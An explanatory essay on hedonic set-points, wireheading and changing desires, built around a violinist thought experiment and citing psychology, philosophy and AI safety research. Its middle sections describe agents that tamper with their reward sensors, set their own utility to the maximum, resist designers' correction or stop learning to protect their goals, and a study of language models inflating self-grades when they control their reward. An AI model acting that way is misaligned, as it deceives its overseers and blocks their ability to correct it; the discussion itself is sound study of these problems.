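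This reversal depends on several assumptions. The violinist weighs outcomes only by how they feel and how likely they are, not by duty or curiosity. The value of death stays fixed while the value of everything else rises. She also knows how much better her life has become and takes it into account. The reversal occurs because her choice affects how long she lives. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, shows that if an agent lives for a fixed number of steps, T, adding c to every reward adds the same total, T·c, whatever the agent does, so its best course of action stays the same.

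The general form of the argument is standard in economics. Goudie, Mukherjee and colleagues (2012), in *Happiness as a driver of risk-avoiding behavior*, prove that a person who gets more out of life should, other things being equal, put more effort into staying alive. They then looked at seat belt use in a survey of 313,354 Americans. Of those who were very satisfied with their lives, 86.7 percent said they always wore a seat belt, compared with 77.2 percent of the very dissatisfied. A gap remained after they controlled for age, income, education and many other factors. Among 13,027 younger Americans, those more satisfied in 2001 were somewhat less likely to report a car accident in 2008.

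These figures fit the prediction but don't establish the cause, since a careful temperament might make people both satisfied and safe. Goudie and colleagues tried to address this by studying widowhood, which lowers satisfaction and was followed by less seat belt use. But a bereaved driver may be distracted, or may have lost the person who used to remind her to buckle up. Goudie and colleagues also cite experiments by the psychologist Alice Isen, who improved students' moods with a McDonald's gift certificate. The students became more willing to take low-risk bets and less willing to take high-risk ones.

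Whether the violinist's new caution is a loss depends on why she used to go out. The more pleasant the clinic makes her life, the more she has to lose by risking it for anything else. She might say that this explains her caution and that her preferences are the same. That is a fair answer if she went out only for the feeling. But if she valued being adventurous, or had volunteered to rescue people at sea, the shift makes her less willing to do something she cared about.

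A higher baseline can also leave the violinist's estimates of outcomes she hasn't tried unchanged. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) explains that adding a positive constant to a program's rewards is equivalent to starting it with lower estimates of how rewarding every action will be. As the program learns, its estimates for familiar actions rise, but those for untried actions stay too low, so it keeps choosing the familiar ones. If the violinist woke up one morning delighted with her usual repertoire, she too might stop learning new pieces, unless she realised that they would delight her as well.

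### When desire does not follow feeling

So far the violinist has chosen whatever would feel best. Robson and Samuelson distinguish *decision utility*, the value that guides a choice, from *experienced utility*, the reward a person gets from that choice. For example, people considering a move to California expect to be much happier there, but Californians are no happier than anyone else.

If the clinic raises only experienced utility, the violinist still decides by the old numbers, 5.4 against 5, and goes out. Her preferences have survived. But if she wants the most pleasant life, she now makes a mistake whenever she goes out.

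The opposite can happen too. A person can want something more without liking it more, so a procedure might strengthen her desire for some activities much more than for others while leaving the order in which she enjoys them unchanged. She would then make different choices without enjoying anything differently.

### Whether pain has to hurt

The computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, whom Tomasik quotes, raises an objection that applies even to a perfect shift. If an engineer made all of a robot's negative rewards positive by adding a constant, and its behaviour didn't change, the robot would still yell for help when injured, as if it were suffering, so "it seems that the pain would not have been banished after all".

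This would be a serious problem for Pearce if behaviour settled how an agent feels, but a diner can leave a good restaurant for a better one without suffering in the first. Tomasik suggests that the difference between pleasure and pain may lie in whether an agent seeks an experience or tries to escape it, and he cites evidence that the human brain uses partly separate systems for the two. If so, the clinic could replace some avoidance with seeking. It is less clear that this would work if the violinist put her hand on a hot stove, because she would need something to interrupt whatever else she was enjoying.

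Children who feel no pain show how much people depend on it to avoid injury. James Cox and colleagues (2006) studied six such children from three families in northern Pakistan, all with mutations that disabled the gene SCN9A. All six had bitten and injured their lips or tongues, and most had broken bones or bone infections that nobody noticed until the children limped or stopped using a limb. The boy who prompted the study pushed knives through his arms and walked on burning coals for an audience. He died before his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof.

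Six children are a small sample, and doctors may never hear of people with milder forms of the condition. The children also had no signal of injury at all, so their cases show the danger of setting a to 0 for bodily harm but not what would happen if injury felt less good than health.

The surgeon Paul Brand tried something closer to that, as he recounts in *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993, with Philip Yancey). He fitted people who had lost feeling in their hands or feet with pressure sensors that triggered a sound or light, but they often ignored the warnings. Electric shocks to a part of the body that could still feel were more effective, but some patients switched the system off when they wanted to do something that would trigger a shock. This suggests that a warning has to be unpleasant and hard to escape. However, Brand's signals came from a clumsy device, and patients lost nothing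 by ignoring them. In Pearce's scheme, ignoring an injury would mean losing a great deal of pleasure.

The most encouraging case for Pearce is Jo Cameron, a retired teacher from the Scottish Highlands. At 66 she needed no painkillers after a hand operation that usually causes considerable pain. Abdella Habib and colleagues (2019) found that she lacks a stretch of DNA in a gene they named FAAH-OUT, and also carries a common variant of the neighbouring gene FAAH. FAAH makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance the body produces, and Cameron has unusually high levels of it in her blood. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panics, even in dangerous situations.

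Cameron had worked, married and raised children without knowing that she was unusual, so a person can evidently have ordinary goals and very little distress. But she is forgetful, she often burned herself without noticing until she smelled burning, and her hip had badly degenerated before anyone found out. She is also only one person, and her cheerfulness may have causes besides her genes.

Even part of her condition has also proved hard to reproduce with a drug. In a trial of 74 people with arthritic knees, published in 2012, a drug that blocks the same enzyme raised anandamide but relieved pain no better than a placebo. The trial lasted only weeks, however, whereas Cameron has had her mutations since conception.

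### High spirits and mania

Some people are cheerful, energetic and confident most of the time, which psychiatrists call a hyperthymic temperament. Pearce treats them as an example of what higher hedonic set-points might be like. Elie Karam and colleagues (2010) interviewed a national sample of 1,320 Lebanese adults and found that people with this temperament had a lower risk of most mental disorders but a higher risk of substance abuse and problems with impulse control. The survey doesn't show whether good moods cause the impulsiveness. Hyperthymia also includes sociability and drive, so it isn't a clean test of adding b.

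Mild discontent may also be useful. Shigehiro Oishi, Ed Diener and Richard Lucas (2007), using several datasets, one with 118,519 people, found that the happiest people did best in close relationships and volunteering, while those slightly less happy did best in income and education. Perhaps a little dissatisfaction makes people work harder, or perhaps ambitious people are harder to please.

Low mood may also help people give up goals they can't reach. Carsten Wrosch and Gregory Miller (2009) followed 97 teenage girls and found that those who began with more depressive symptoms later became better at letting go of such goals. Those who improved went on to have fewer symptoms. If low mood caused the improvement, a gradient of mood could have the same effect only if pursuing a hopeless goal still felt clearly worse than pursuing a new one.

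Mania is the outcome Pearce most needs to avoid. Fiona Murphy and colleagues (2001) asked 18 manic patients to guess which of two colours of box hid a token and to bet on their guess. The patients chose the less likely colour more often than healthy people did, and the sicker patients made worse choices. The sample was small, and the patients' other symptoms, such as distractibility, could explain the result.

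Mania is nevertheless evidence against treating a real mood as a number added to everything. In the worked example, a lift makes the violinist more cautious, but people in manic states typically become reckless, because a few exciting projects draw them in and they expect to succeed. Mania changes the size of some rewards relative to others, and it also changes people's beliefs about the odds. Pearce observes that someone with euphoric mania may see nothing wrong, since everything feels right. He admits on HedWeb that scientists don't yet know what stops extreme happiness from turning into mania, and says they must find out before anyone can safely try to make heritable changes to mood.

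### What happens to choice when emotion fails

If feelings keep preferences in order, damage to the brain systems that produce them should disturb people's choices. Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues (1994) tested this with four decks of cards. Two decks paid $100 a card, but penalties left players $250 down for every ten cards. The other two paid $50 a card and left players $250 up after penalties. Forty-four healthy people gradually moved to the better decks. Six patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, an area involved in emotion, kept choosing the worse ones. Damasio concluded that bodily feelings steer us away from bad options, often before we know why.

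Other researchers dispute this. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned 20 healthy players more carefully and found that they usually knew which decks were better when they chose them, so unconscious feelings may not have been guiding them. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) noticed that the bad decks begin with large wins, so players have to unlearn an early preference for them. When they rearranged the cards so the losses came early, patients with similar damage chose about as well as healthy people.

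A later experiment by Fellows and Farah (2007) tested rankings more directly, without gambling. They asked people to choose which they preferred from many pairs of foods, colours or famous people. Patients with this damage were more likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and then C to A. This is good evidence that the area helps keep preferences consistent. But all these patient studies used small groups, and an injury there may disrupt comparison or memory as well as feeling. None of the studies tested people whose feelings were intact but unusually good.

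### Gómez-Emilsson's cycle of euphorias

Keeping a person's feelings high without letting one pleasure take over her life is partly a design problem, and Gómez-Emilsson (2016) proposed a solution in *Wireheading Done Right*. He distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. *Fast euphoria* is the excitement of stimulants or of looking forward to something. *Slow euphoria* is the ease that comes from opioids, a massage or a hug. *Spiritual euphoria* comes from prayer, philosophy or psychedelic drugs.

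Gómez-Emilsson thinks past attempts at wireheading have failed in two main ways. Drugs trigger feedback that weakens each dose and makes people feel worse afterwards. Electrodes seem to avoid this, but someone who masters a single kind of euphoria may get trapped in it. Fast euphoria is especially risky because it reinforces whatever the person is doing at the time, which he says can "mess up one's preference architecture". People on methamphetamine, for instance, may repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours.

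Gómez-Emilsson's remedy is to rewire the brain so that each kind of euphoria temporarily dulls itself and makes a different one easier to reach. He imagines two friends, Link and Leona, who go through all three kinds every day. They work with zest in the morning, have strange and creative experiences in the afternoon, and relax blissfully at night. They never crave more of what they have just had, so they move on to the next euphoria. They also have jobs, which matters to him because he fears that people who feel good but produce nothing will lose out to "pure replicators", beings that care only about surviving and multiplying.

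All this is speculation. He cites his own analysis of mood reports from hundreds of thousands of social network users, which showed that some emotions tend to lead to others. This helps describe moods, but it doesn't show that anyone could engineer the cycle, and he expects the research to cost billions of dollars.

The design would protect the violinist's preferences from one real danger, since no single pleasure could crowd out the rest, but it would do little else to preserve them. Gómez-Emilsson lists seven traits that redesigned people should have, including constant positive feeling, an accurate picture of their surroundings and the ability to produce socially useful information. The list doesn't include continuing to care about what they cared about before. They would explore the states they find most valuable, "as judged by themselves at the time", and by then the violinist could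 have long since lost interest in music.

The cycle also depends little on events. If the violinist plays in the evening, she will be on stage as her brain turns to rest, and if a friend dies overnight, she will still wake up full of zest. Ordinary appetites have rhythms too, and nobody thinks hunger destroys a preference for music. But to keep her preferences, she would need feelings that still tracked, within each phase, how her concerts and her friends were doing. Pearce's gradients require this, while Gómez-Emilsson mostly requires that she keep functioning.

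### Grief and anger that do not hurt

Under Pearce's scheme, the news of that death would still lower the violinist's mood, perhaps from ecstatic to content. Her grief would still be about her friend, in the sense that she would believe her friend was dead, think about her often, and give up almost anything to have her back.

Many people will feel that something is missing from painless grief. Martha Nussbaum, in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), holds that an emotion is a judgement of value, so that to grieve is to recognise that someone hugely important is gone. On that view a person could seemingly grieve without pain by making the judgement without the ache. But a judgement about how much someone mattered has to be vivid as well as correct, and it is hard to see how the violinist could take in the size of her loss while feeling content. A small dip in mood might represent a friend's death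 as something like a cancelled holiday. To avoid this, the clinic would have to keep *a* large, so that her mood could still fall a long way.

Evidence from bereaved people suggests that someone can love a husband or wife for decades without lasting depression after losing them. George Bonanno and colleagues (2002) followed 205 older people from before the death of their husband or wife until 18 months afterwards. Nearly half had low levels of depression throughout, and their marriages had not been noticeably worse than other people's. Many still had pangs of grief and yearned for the dead.

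The philosopher Dan Moller, in *Love and Death* (2007), finds such resilience troubling. He argues that if we recover quickly, we lose sight of how much the dead meant to us, though he doesn't think we should wish for years of misery. His worry applies more strongly to the violinist, who would never be miserable. She could answer that her actions, such as looking after her friend's children, show how much the friend meant to her. That would be convincing if she made real sacrifices to do it, but less so if it were just another activity she enjoyed.

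Anger is easier to keep without the pain. Aristotle defined anger as a desire for revenge accompanied by pain, but he added that looking forward to the revenge also brings some pleasure. If the manager of the violinist's orchestra cheated her out of her fee, she could know that he had wronged her, want him to pay, and enjoy the fight. Her anger would still be about the fee. But she might come to like being angry, which would give her a reason to hope he cheated her again.

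## Why a planner refuses some changes to its goals and accepts others

Desire replacement, unlike a baseline shift, is meant to change what the violinist wants. She has reason to refuse it because she now wants to give concerts, and she foresees that after the operation she would be content to count grass instead. The same reasoning favours targeted rewiring that makes her enjoy practising scales, since she would then play better.

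Computer scientists have worked out this reasoning in detail for artificial agents, whose goals they can write down exactly. Their results show which kinds of agent would refuse the lawn and which would accept it.

### Gandhi's pill

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* explains that a Gandhi who knows what the pill does expects that taking it would lead him to murder people. He thinks that would be bad, so he refuses. To refuse, he only has to care about the victims and foresee what would happen to them, even if he has no attachment to his own character or fear of change.

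In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that almost all systems able to improve themselves will protect their *utility functions*, which score outcomes by how desirable they are. A system that alters its utility function alters everything it does from then on. In the lecture transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. By the agent's old standard, this is worse than losing interest in books, because it now works against what it used to want.

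A planner refuses a change to its goals because of the expected consequences, so it may accept one that would serve its current goals. Omohundro mentions three exceptions to the usual refusal. An agent might have a peculiar goal about the contents of its own utility function. It might delete a part of that function that takes up a lot of memory, if it expects never to use that part. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is more relevant to people. An agent can deter others by coming to value retribution, even when retribution harms the agent itself, and letting them know. Suppose the violinist's manager cheats her because he knows she would rather play than sue. If she acquired a strong desire for revenge and he found out, he might start paying her, which would let her give more concerts and so serve her original goals.

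The LessWrong user erratio asks whether anything could persuade Gandhi to take the pill that would make him willing to kill, and imagines a case where only he could kill a researcher who is about to complete a dangerous AI. Gandhi has a reason to take the pill if he wants as few people as possible to die by violence, but he has to refuse it if he wants never to kill anyone himself, however many people die.

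### Three ways to judge a changed self

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument mathematically. At each step t, the agent takes an ordinary action and chooses any utility function it likes for the next step. Each function gives every possible history a score from 0 to 1. The agent multiplies the score it expects at each future step k by γ^(k−t), where γ is between 0 and 1, so that the near future counts for more, and then adds up the results.

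Three kinds of agent do this sum differently.

- The *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. It maximises the expected sum of γ^(k−t) · u_(k+1)(h_k).
- The *ignorant* agent scores every step with its present function, u_t, and assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now. It maximises the expected sum of γ^(k−t) · u_t(h_k) on that assumption.
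- The *realistic* agent also scores every step with u_t, but it predicts what its changed self would actually do.

"Hedonistic" is a label for a way of keeping score, and the agent need not feel anything.

The first theorem concerns the hedonistic agent, which can do no better than to install a function that nothing can disappoint. Let u′ equal 1 for every history, and let π′ be the policy of installing u′ at every step. Then for any policy π and any history h,

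V_he(π, h) ≤ V_he(π′, h) = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

No step can score more than 1, so an agent can do no better than score 1 at every step. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug through which it can set its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. It then gains nothing by playing well, and may act only to stop anyone from changing it back. The same result holds for a hedonistic agent even if it correctly predicts its own later behaviour.

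The second theorem shows that the ignorant agent is indifferent. If the policies π and π* differ only in the change they make to the agent at one step, then

V_ig(π*, h) = V_ig(π, h).

The agent expects to carry on as before either way, so it might install a ruinous goal by accident.

The third theorem is the precise version of Gandhi's refusal. Let Q_re(h, a) be the value, by the agent's first utility function, of taking action a after history h. If the realistic agent's first policy, π₁, is the best one by that function, then any policy π_t that it later adopts is just as good:

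Q_re(h, π_t(h)) = Q_re(h, π₁(h)).

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent adopted a successor that would do worse by the original measure in some situation it might meet. It could have expected to do better by keeping π₁, so adopting that successor was not its best choice, contrary to the assumption. The theorem covers only histories that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a later policy may do badly in situations that never arise.

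Everitt and colleagues admit it is nearly tautological that a realistic agent scores well on its initial utility function, since that is what it maximises. They also prove that no optimal policy for such an agent allows a harmful change, even when the agent breaks ties at random. In 2012, Bill Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, which is also true of the ignorant agent.

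### Ten, a thousand and fourteen

Suppose an agent that leaves itself alone will produce 10 units of what it now values. It could replace its goals with new ones that would score 1,000 by their own measure and 0 by the present one. Or it could keep its goals and give itself more drive, which would yield 14 units by the present measure. (Dividing every number by 1,000 makes them fit the model.)

| Agent | Value of no change | Value of new goals | Value of more drive | Choice |
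|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 1,000 | 14 | New goals |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | 10 | Any of the three |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | 14 | More drive |

The ignorant agent expects 10 in each case because it assumes its behaviour won't change. If it happens to pick the new goals, it will get 0 by the measure it used to choose them.

Suppose the violinist measures outcomes by the number of good concerts she gives in a year. If she is a realistic agent, she refuses a change that would make her care about the lawn instead, because she expects it to lead to fewer good concerts. She accepts targeted rewiring that she hopes will give her more drive, because she expects it to lead to more. These choices are consistent because she judges both changes by the same standard, and she doesn't need a general view about whether people should alter their brains.

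The hedonistic agent's score of 1,000 can't yet be compared with the 10, because the first measures success at counting grass, the second measures concerts, and we haven't established how much grass is worth a concert. If the clinic rescaled the new goals so that a perfect life on the lawn scored 5, the hedonistic agent would refuse the operation, even though that life would be the same. Everitt and colleagues put every utility function on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the problem harder to see but doesn't solve it. A hedonist might answer that pleasure is the common scale. But then the agent valued pleasure all along, and it can welcome the lawn as a realistic agent whose goal never changed.

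The third theorem doesn't quite cover the offer of more drive, because it assumes an agent that already acts perfectly by its own standard and so gains nothing from extra drive. The violinist judges that she should practise and then skips her scales, which leaves room for improvement between 10 and 14. Everitt and colleagues likewise allow that an agent might benefit from a change that made it compute faster. They consider it an advantage of their result that designers needn't punish all self-modification, since a penalty would also rule out useful changes.

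### What goal preservation requires

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, list three assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent predicts possible futures and judges them by its present utility function.
2. It can predict how changing itself would change what it does.
3. Its utility function does not itself favour the change.

Some common learning programs break each of these conditions. Model-free programs, which learn from experience which actions bring reward without predicting the actions' effects, break the first. Q-learning, which values each action as if the program will always act optimally afterwards, breaks the second. Programs that learn their goals as they go along may break the third.

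People can violate all three assumptions. A smoker who lights up out of habit isn't judging futures. Someone who tries heroin, sure of stopping after a week, has misjudged how the drug will affect later choices. The third assumption fails whenever a person wants their own goals to change. A student may hope that university will change what he cares about, and the violinist wishes she wanted to practise. The change serves their present goals, so the argument gives them no reason to resist it.

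### Agents that want the signal

The theorems don't specify what the agent's goals are about, so an agent whose utility function is about a signal can wirehead while keeping that function intact. Omohundro's example is a chess robot with an internal register that records how many games it has won. If the robot's goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can raise the number without playing chess, but a false number doesn't help it if its goal is to win games.

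*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) formalizes the two goals. Let B(s|a) be the probability the agent assigns to the world being in state s after action a, and B(r|s) the probability that it receives reward r in that state.

- A reward maximiser chooses the action with the highest Σ B(s|a) · B(r|s) · r.
- A utility agent chooses the action with the highest Σ B(s|a) · u(s).

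The reward, r, does not appear in the second formula. Everitt and Hutter credit Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011) with showing that reward maximisers will take control of their reward signal, and Hibbard (2012) with proposing utility agents as the remedy.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the agent expects to win 60 percent of its chess games and lose the rest. Playing honestly is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per game to either agent. Each could instead jam its sensor so that it always reports a win, but would forfeit the game by doing so. The reward maximiser jams the sensor because it values the reported win at 1, while the utility agent keeps playing honestly because it values the forfeit at −1.

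A reward maximiser that jams its sensor has fully achieved its goal. Only its designers, who wanted it to play chess, have grounds to call the result counterfeit. A farsighted reward maximiser would also protect its goal as firmly as Gandhi protects his. It would refuse a pill that would make it care about chess, because it would foresee a future in which its sensor sometimes reported losses. Everitt and Hutter compare the two agents' choices to the debate over Nozick's experience machine, which a reward maximiser would enter and a utility agent would not.

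Building a utility agent is harder than it sounds, because somebody has to specify u, and few people could do that for a goal like making humans happy. One alternative is an agent that starts out uncertain about its goals and learns them from evidence. Such an agent may be tempted to tamper with the evidence so that it points to goals that are easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter's solution is to let the agent take only actions that preserve its expected beliefs about its goals. If C(u) is the probability it now gives to u being its true utility function, an acceptable action must satisfy

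C(u) = Σ B(r|s) · C(u|s, r).

The right-hand side is the average of the beliefs the agent expects to hold after seeing the reward. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge, where seeing milk should change what I believe but deciding to look should not.

The same rule would help a violinist who wasn't sure whether she loved music or only the applause. She could find out by playing to an empty room for a month. But if she hoped to find that she didn't care about music, so that she could stop practicing scales, it would be cheating to choose a month when she had flu.

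Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when a model controls its own reward during training. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit sums and summarise news stories in a sentence. In one condition, the reward was an outside score for the answer. In a second, the model also graded itself, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. After training on summaries, the self-grades exceeded the outside scores by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they determined the reward, and by about 0.55 when they didn't. The models were overconfident in both cases, but much more so when they controlled the reward. Llama's summaries received an outside score of about 0.05 when it set its own reward, compared with about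 0.20 when the outside score was the reward. The inflation was smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20, and Mistral still got about three-quarters of its sums right while inflating its grades. This is good evidence that training strengthens whatever raises the reward, at least in small models on simple tasks, but it doesn't show that either model foresaw the result or planned to exploit it.

### Which of these agents people resemble

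In an essay on why organisms rarely fake their own rewards, Tomasik (2014) thinks people are mostly like utility agents. He writes a parent's utility function as a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on her own happiness and 0.5 on each child's. An experience machine would provide for her happiness but not her children's, so plugging in would be a loss by her present values.

But whether she would lose depends on the numbers. Suppose she and her two children are each at 6. Since she counts each child at half weight, the total is 6 + 3 + 3 = 12. If the machine would raise her to 10 while her abandoned children sank to 1, the total would be 10 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 11, and she should refuse. If it would raise her to 12, the total would be 13, and she should plug in. She would be judging by her present goals in both cases.

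Tomasik expects that agents generally won't wirehead, because they are either too stupid to know how or clever enough to see that it would defeat their goals. He calls this speculative, and it leaves out agents that are clever enough to work out how to wirehead but not to predict what the first try will do to them. Many drug users are in that position. He also notes that people can't believe things at will, which makes some rewards hard to fake, but they can change their beliefs indirectly, for instance by joining a cult that they expect to persuade them.

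Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, explains how someone whose brain learns from reward could want things other than reward. He imagines an agent who plans according to her desires, and a little demon that edits them. If she desires something by 10 points and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon weakens the desire. It doesn't understand the world, so it credits or blames whatever she is thinking about at the time. The demon stands for learning mechanisms that involve the hypothalamus and brainstem. Agent and demon together form a system that pursues reward, but the agent herself wants food, friends and whatever else the demon has made attractive. This resembles Garson's reinforcement hedonism, in which pleasure sustains desires for things other than pleasure.

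Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, wanting more reward if other things are equal, from a strong drive, wanting only reward. He thinks almost all humans have only the weak drive. One of his reasons is that people learn to want something new only when a reward surprises them. A child learns that candy predicts a certain reward and comes to want candy. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward, but the reward no longer surprises her, so her desire stays attached to candy.

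An electrode would remove that protection. Its first burst would be a large, unexpected reward, and the demon would attach a desire to whatever was at hand, much as Olds's rats came to want a pedal. Byrnes's account is a theoretical sketch, not an experimental result, but it can explain why the same person might refuse the electrode beforehand and crave it afterwards. A violinist who understood this would see the first press as a change to their goals, much like Gandhi's pill.

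Byrnes also observes that we don't protect all our preferences. He prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and wouldn't mind if that changed, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. He wants chocolate because he enjoys it, so if his taste changes he can order strawberry and lose nothing. He wants his children to do well even if he no longer cares about them in ten years. Goal preservation is therefore a strong reason to protect desires about the world but a weak reason to protect tastes. The violinist could let the clinic change her favourite food but refuse to let it change her love of an audience.

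People's desires also conflict, so it is unclear what their present goals are. Byrnes thinks such conflict is inevitable if something as simple as his demon edits the desires, and gives the example of wanting both to get up early and to stay in bed. Targeted rewiring would serve the violinist's desire to play well but go against her wish to avoid scales, since it would lead to years of practice.

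Omohundro expects self-improving agents to remove such conflicts because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can keep buying tickets from one city to the next and never end up anywhere better. Dropping any one of the three preferences would end the cycle, but the cost of the tickets doesn't show which one to drop. The violinist could also end her conflict in more than one way, by learning to love scales or by giving up concerts. She has to decide which desire has more authority before she can use this argument to choose which change to accept.

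### The murderer's pill

Gandhi's reasoning also works for a murderer, who would refuse a pill that would make him a pacifist because he expects it to lead to fewer murders. The same applies to the violinist after her desires were replaced. If the clinic offered to restore her love of music, she would compare 1,000 on the lawn with 0 on the stage, measured by her new desires, and refuse. She follows the same rule correctly before and after the change. She can use it to work out which choice best serves her current goals, but not whether those goals deserve to be kept.

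Everitt, Lea and Hutter report Nick Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. If he is right, greater intelligence won't make a planner give up a foolish goal, but will help it protect that goal more effectively.

Everitt and colleagues treat this as a danger in their own realistic agent. They measure its performance by its initial utility function, assuming that this function captures what the designers want. If the designers got it wrong, the agent will resist correction. If they meant the agent to keep learning what is valuable, it may modify itself to stop learning, because what it learns could lead its later self away from its present goals. A seventeen-year-old who reasoned this way would have grounds to take a pill that fixed his goals for life, and at forty he would be glad he had taken it because his goals would be the same.

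## Which preferences count when the preferences themselves change

The violinist would refuse the lawn before the operation and refuse to leave it afterwards, so neither refusal shows which life is better for her. Desire theorists have particular trouble with this question because they judge the result by her desires, which the operation changes.

### A drug that feels like nothing

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire, the injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful. The desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour, but you have an ample supply. So you inject yourself at once and spend the rest of the day as you do now.

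In Parfit's example, an addictive drug gives you an intense desire for another dose every morning, and you always have a supply. Most people would rather not become addicted, and would go on regretting it if they did. But that wish might be fairly weak, since the only inconvenience is remembering to carry the drug. A theory that judges a life by its total of fulfilled desires, which Parfit calls *summative*, therefore implies that the drug makes your life better, because it gives you thousands of strong desires that you can always fulfil. Parfit finds this implausible, and you can agree with him without being a hedonist.

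The obvious repair, ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have, excludes too many desires. Someone in agony very strongly wants to be out of it, and she would prefer not to have that desire, since she wouldn't be in pain if she didn't mind the state she was in. If unwanted desires didn't count, her agony would not be bad for her.

Parfit's own answer is to count only *global* preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of one considered as a whole. You already took the morning cravings into account when you decided you would rather not be an addict, so the theory can leave them out. This works for the drug because you prefer a life without it both before the first injection and after the thousandth. But the operation reverses the violinist's global preferences, so those held before it conflict with those held after.

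Parfit has a rule for conflicts of this kind. Suppose he can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he would be glad of whichever he chose. If we ask only whether he is glad of his actual choice, each evening is better than the other, which is a contradiction. So he compares how glad he would be in each case. If he would be mildly glad of the party and very glad of the play, he would have a better evening at home. By that rule, a delighted grass counter seems better off than a moderately contented violinist.

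### Arneson's pill

Michael St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, adapts a 2006 case by the philosopher Richard Arneson that is closer to the violinist's. Arneson is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove all these attachments. In the original, it would leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. In St. Jules's version, he would want only to read about science, which makes it harder to reject the pill just because the new life is shabby. The new Arneson would be happier, satisfy more of his desires over his lifetime and have no false beliefs about his situation. St. Jules also stipulates that these gains outweigh the frustration of his old desires, including any he had about his life as a whole.

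St. Jules thinks the pill could still be worse for Arneson if Arneson prefers to keep what he has. St. Jules cites Rawls's complaint that people who would give up any loyalty for more satisfaction are "bare persons". A husband who would exchange Sam for any sufficiently absorbing hobby doesn't seem to love Sam in particular. This is persuasive about love, but it doesn't settle whether the exchange would be bad for the husband.

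His main argument depends on which attitudes ever exist. Taking the pill would frustrate desires that Arneson really has, while refusing it would frustrate none, because without it he would never long to spend his life reading about science. But the same reasoning applies to a child whom nobody teaches to read. She may never long for novels, yet most of us think she has missed something.

### Three ways to add up a life

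Suppose the violinist has wanted a long stage career for the past ten years and has thirty years left to live. Her desire for concerts has a strength of 8, and her desire to count grass would have a strength of 10. For each year she has a desire, we add its strength if the desire is fulfilled and subtract it if not. The total depends on which desires count.

| Which desires count | Concerts | Lawn |
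|---|---|---|
| All of them, whenever she has them | 40 × 8 = 320 | 30 × 10 − 10 × 8 = 220 |
| Only those she has at the time they are fulfilled | 30 × 8 = 240 | 30 × 10 = 300 |
| Only those she has whatever she chooses | 10 × 8 = 80 | −10 × 8 = −80 |

If every desire counts, the violinist should keep her concerts, but only because she has wanted them for so long. If she had taken up the violin three years ago, the totals would be 264 for concerts and 276 for the lawn.

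It is also doubtful that desires we no longer have should count at all. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood, 2006) discusses an example from Richard Brandt. All his life, a man has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but a week before the party his tastes change, and from then on he wants easy listening. If decades of wanting rock outweigh his new taste, we would benefit him by playing music he no longer wants to hear. Brandt concluded that no desire theory could deal with changing desires.

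Heathwood replies that a person benefits only from getting something while she still wants it. The man at the party should have easy listening. Someone who wants a simple game today and poetry for the rest of his life does better with poetry. (Heathwood's favourite theory is slightly different. On that one it is enough to believe that we are getting what we want, so a deceived violinist in the experience machine could do as well as a real one.)

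Requiring a desire to exist at the same time as its object makes sense for party music, but it makes the lawn better for the violinist by 300 to 240. Her love of concerts can't count against the operation afterwards, because she no longer has it, and her consent doesn't change the total. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012) imagines a society where most people have themselves wired for pleasure at thirty and the government is tempted to wire the few who refuse. The victims object beforehand, but once they have felt the current, they may want it to continue even more strongly than they objected. If future preferences count like present ones, the government can defend the wiring by citing preferences that the wiring created.

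### Changing the desire instead of the world

*From the Perspective of Prudence* (Heathwood, 2024) defends the idea that changing our desires to fit the world is just as good for us as changing the world to fit our desires. Heathwood is answering Dale Dorsey, who imagines an Air Force pilot named Faith. She has long wanted to be an astronaut and needs only to take some final tests. She could instead take a pill that would make her want, just as strongly, to remain a pilot. Dorsey accepts that she would be equally well off either way, but he thinks taking the pill would be imprudent. On his view, a benefit can't give her a reason to do something if it would be a benefit only because she did it.

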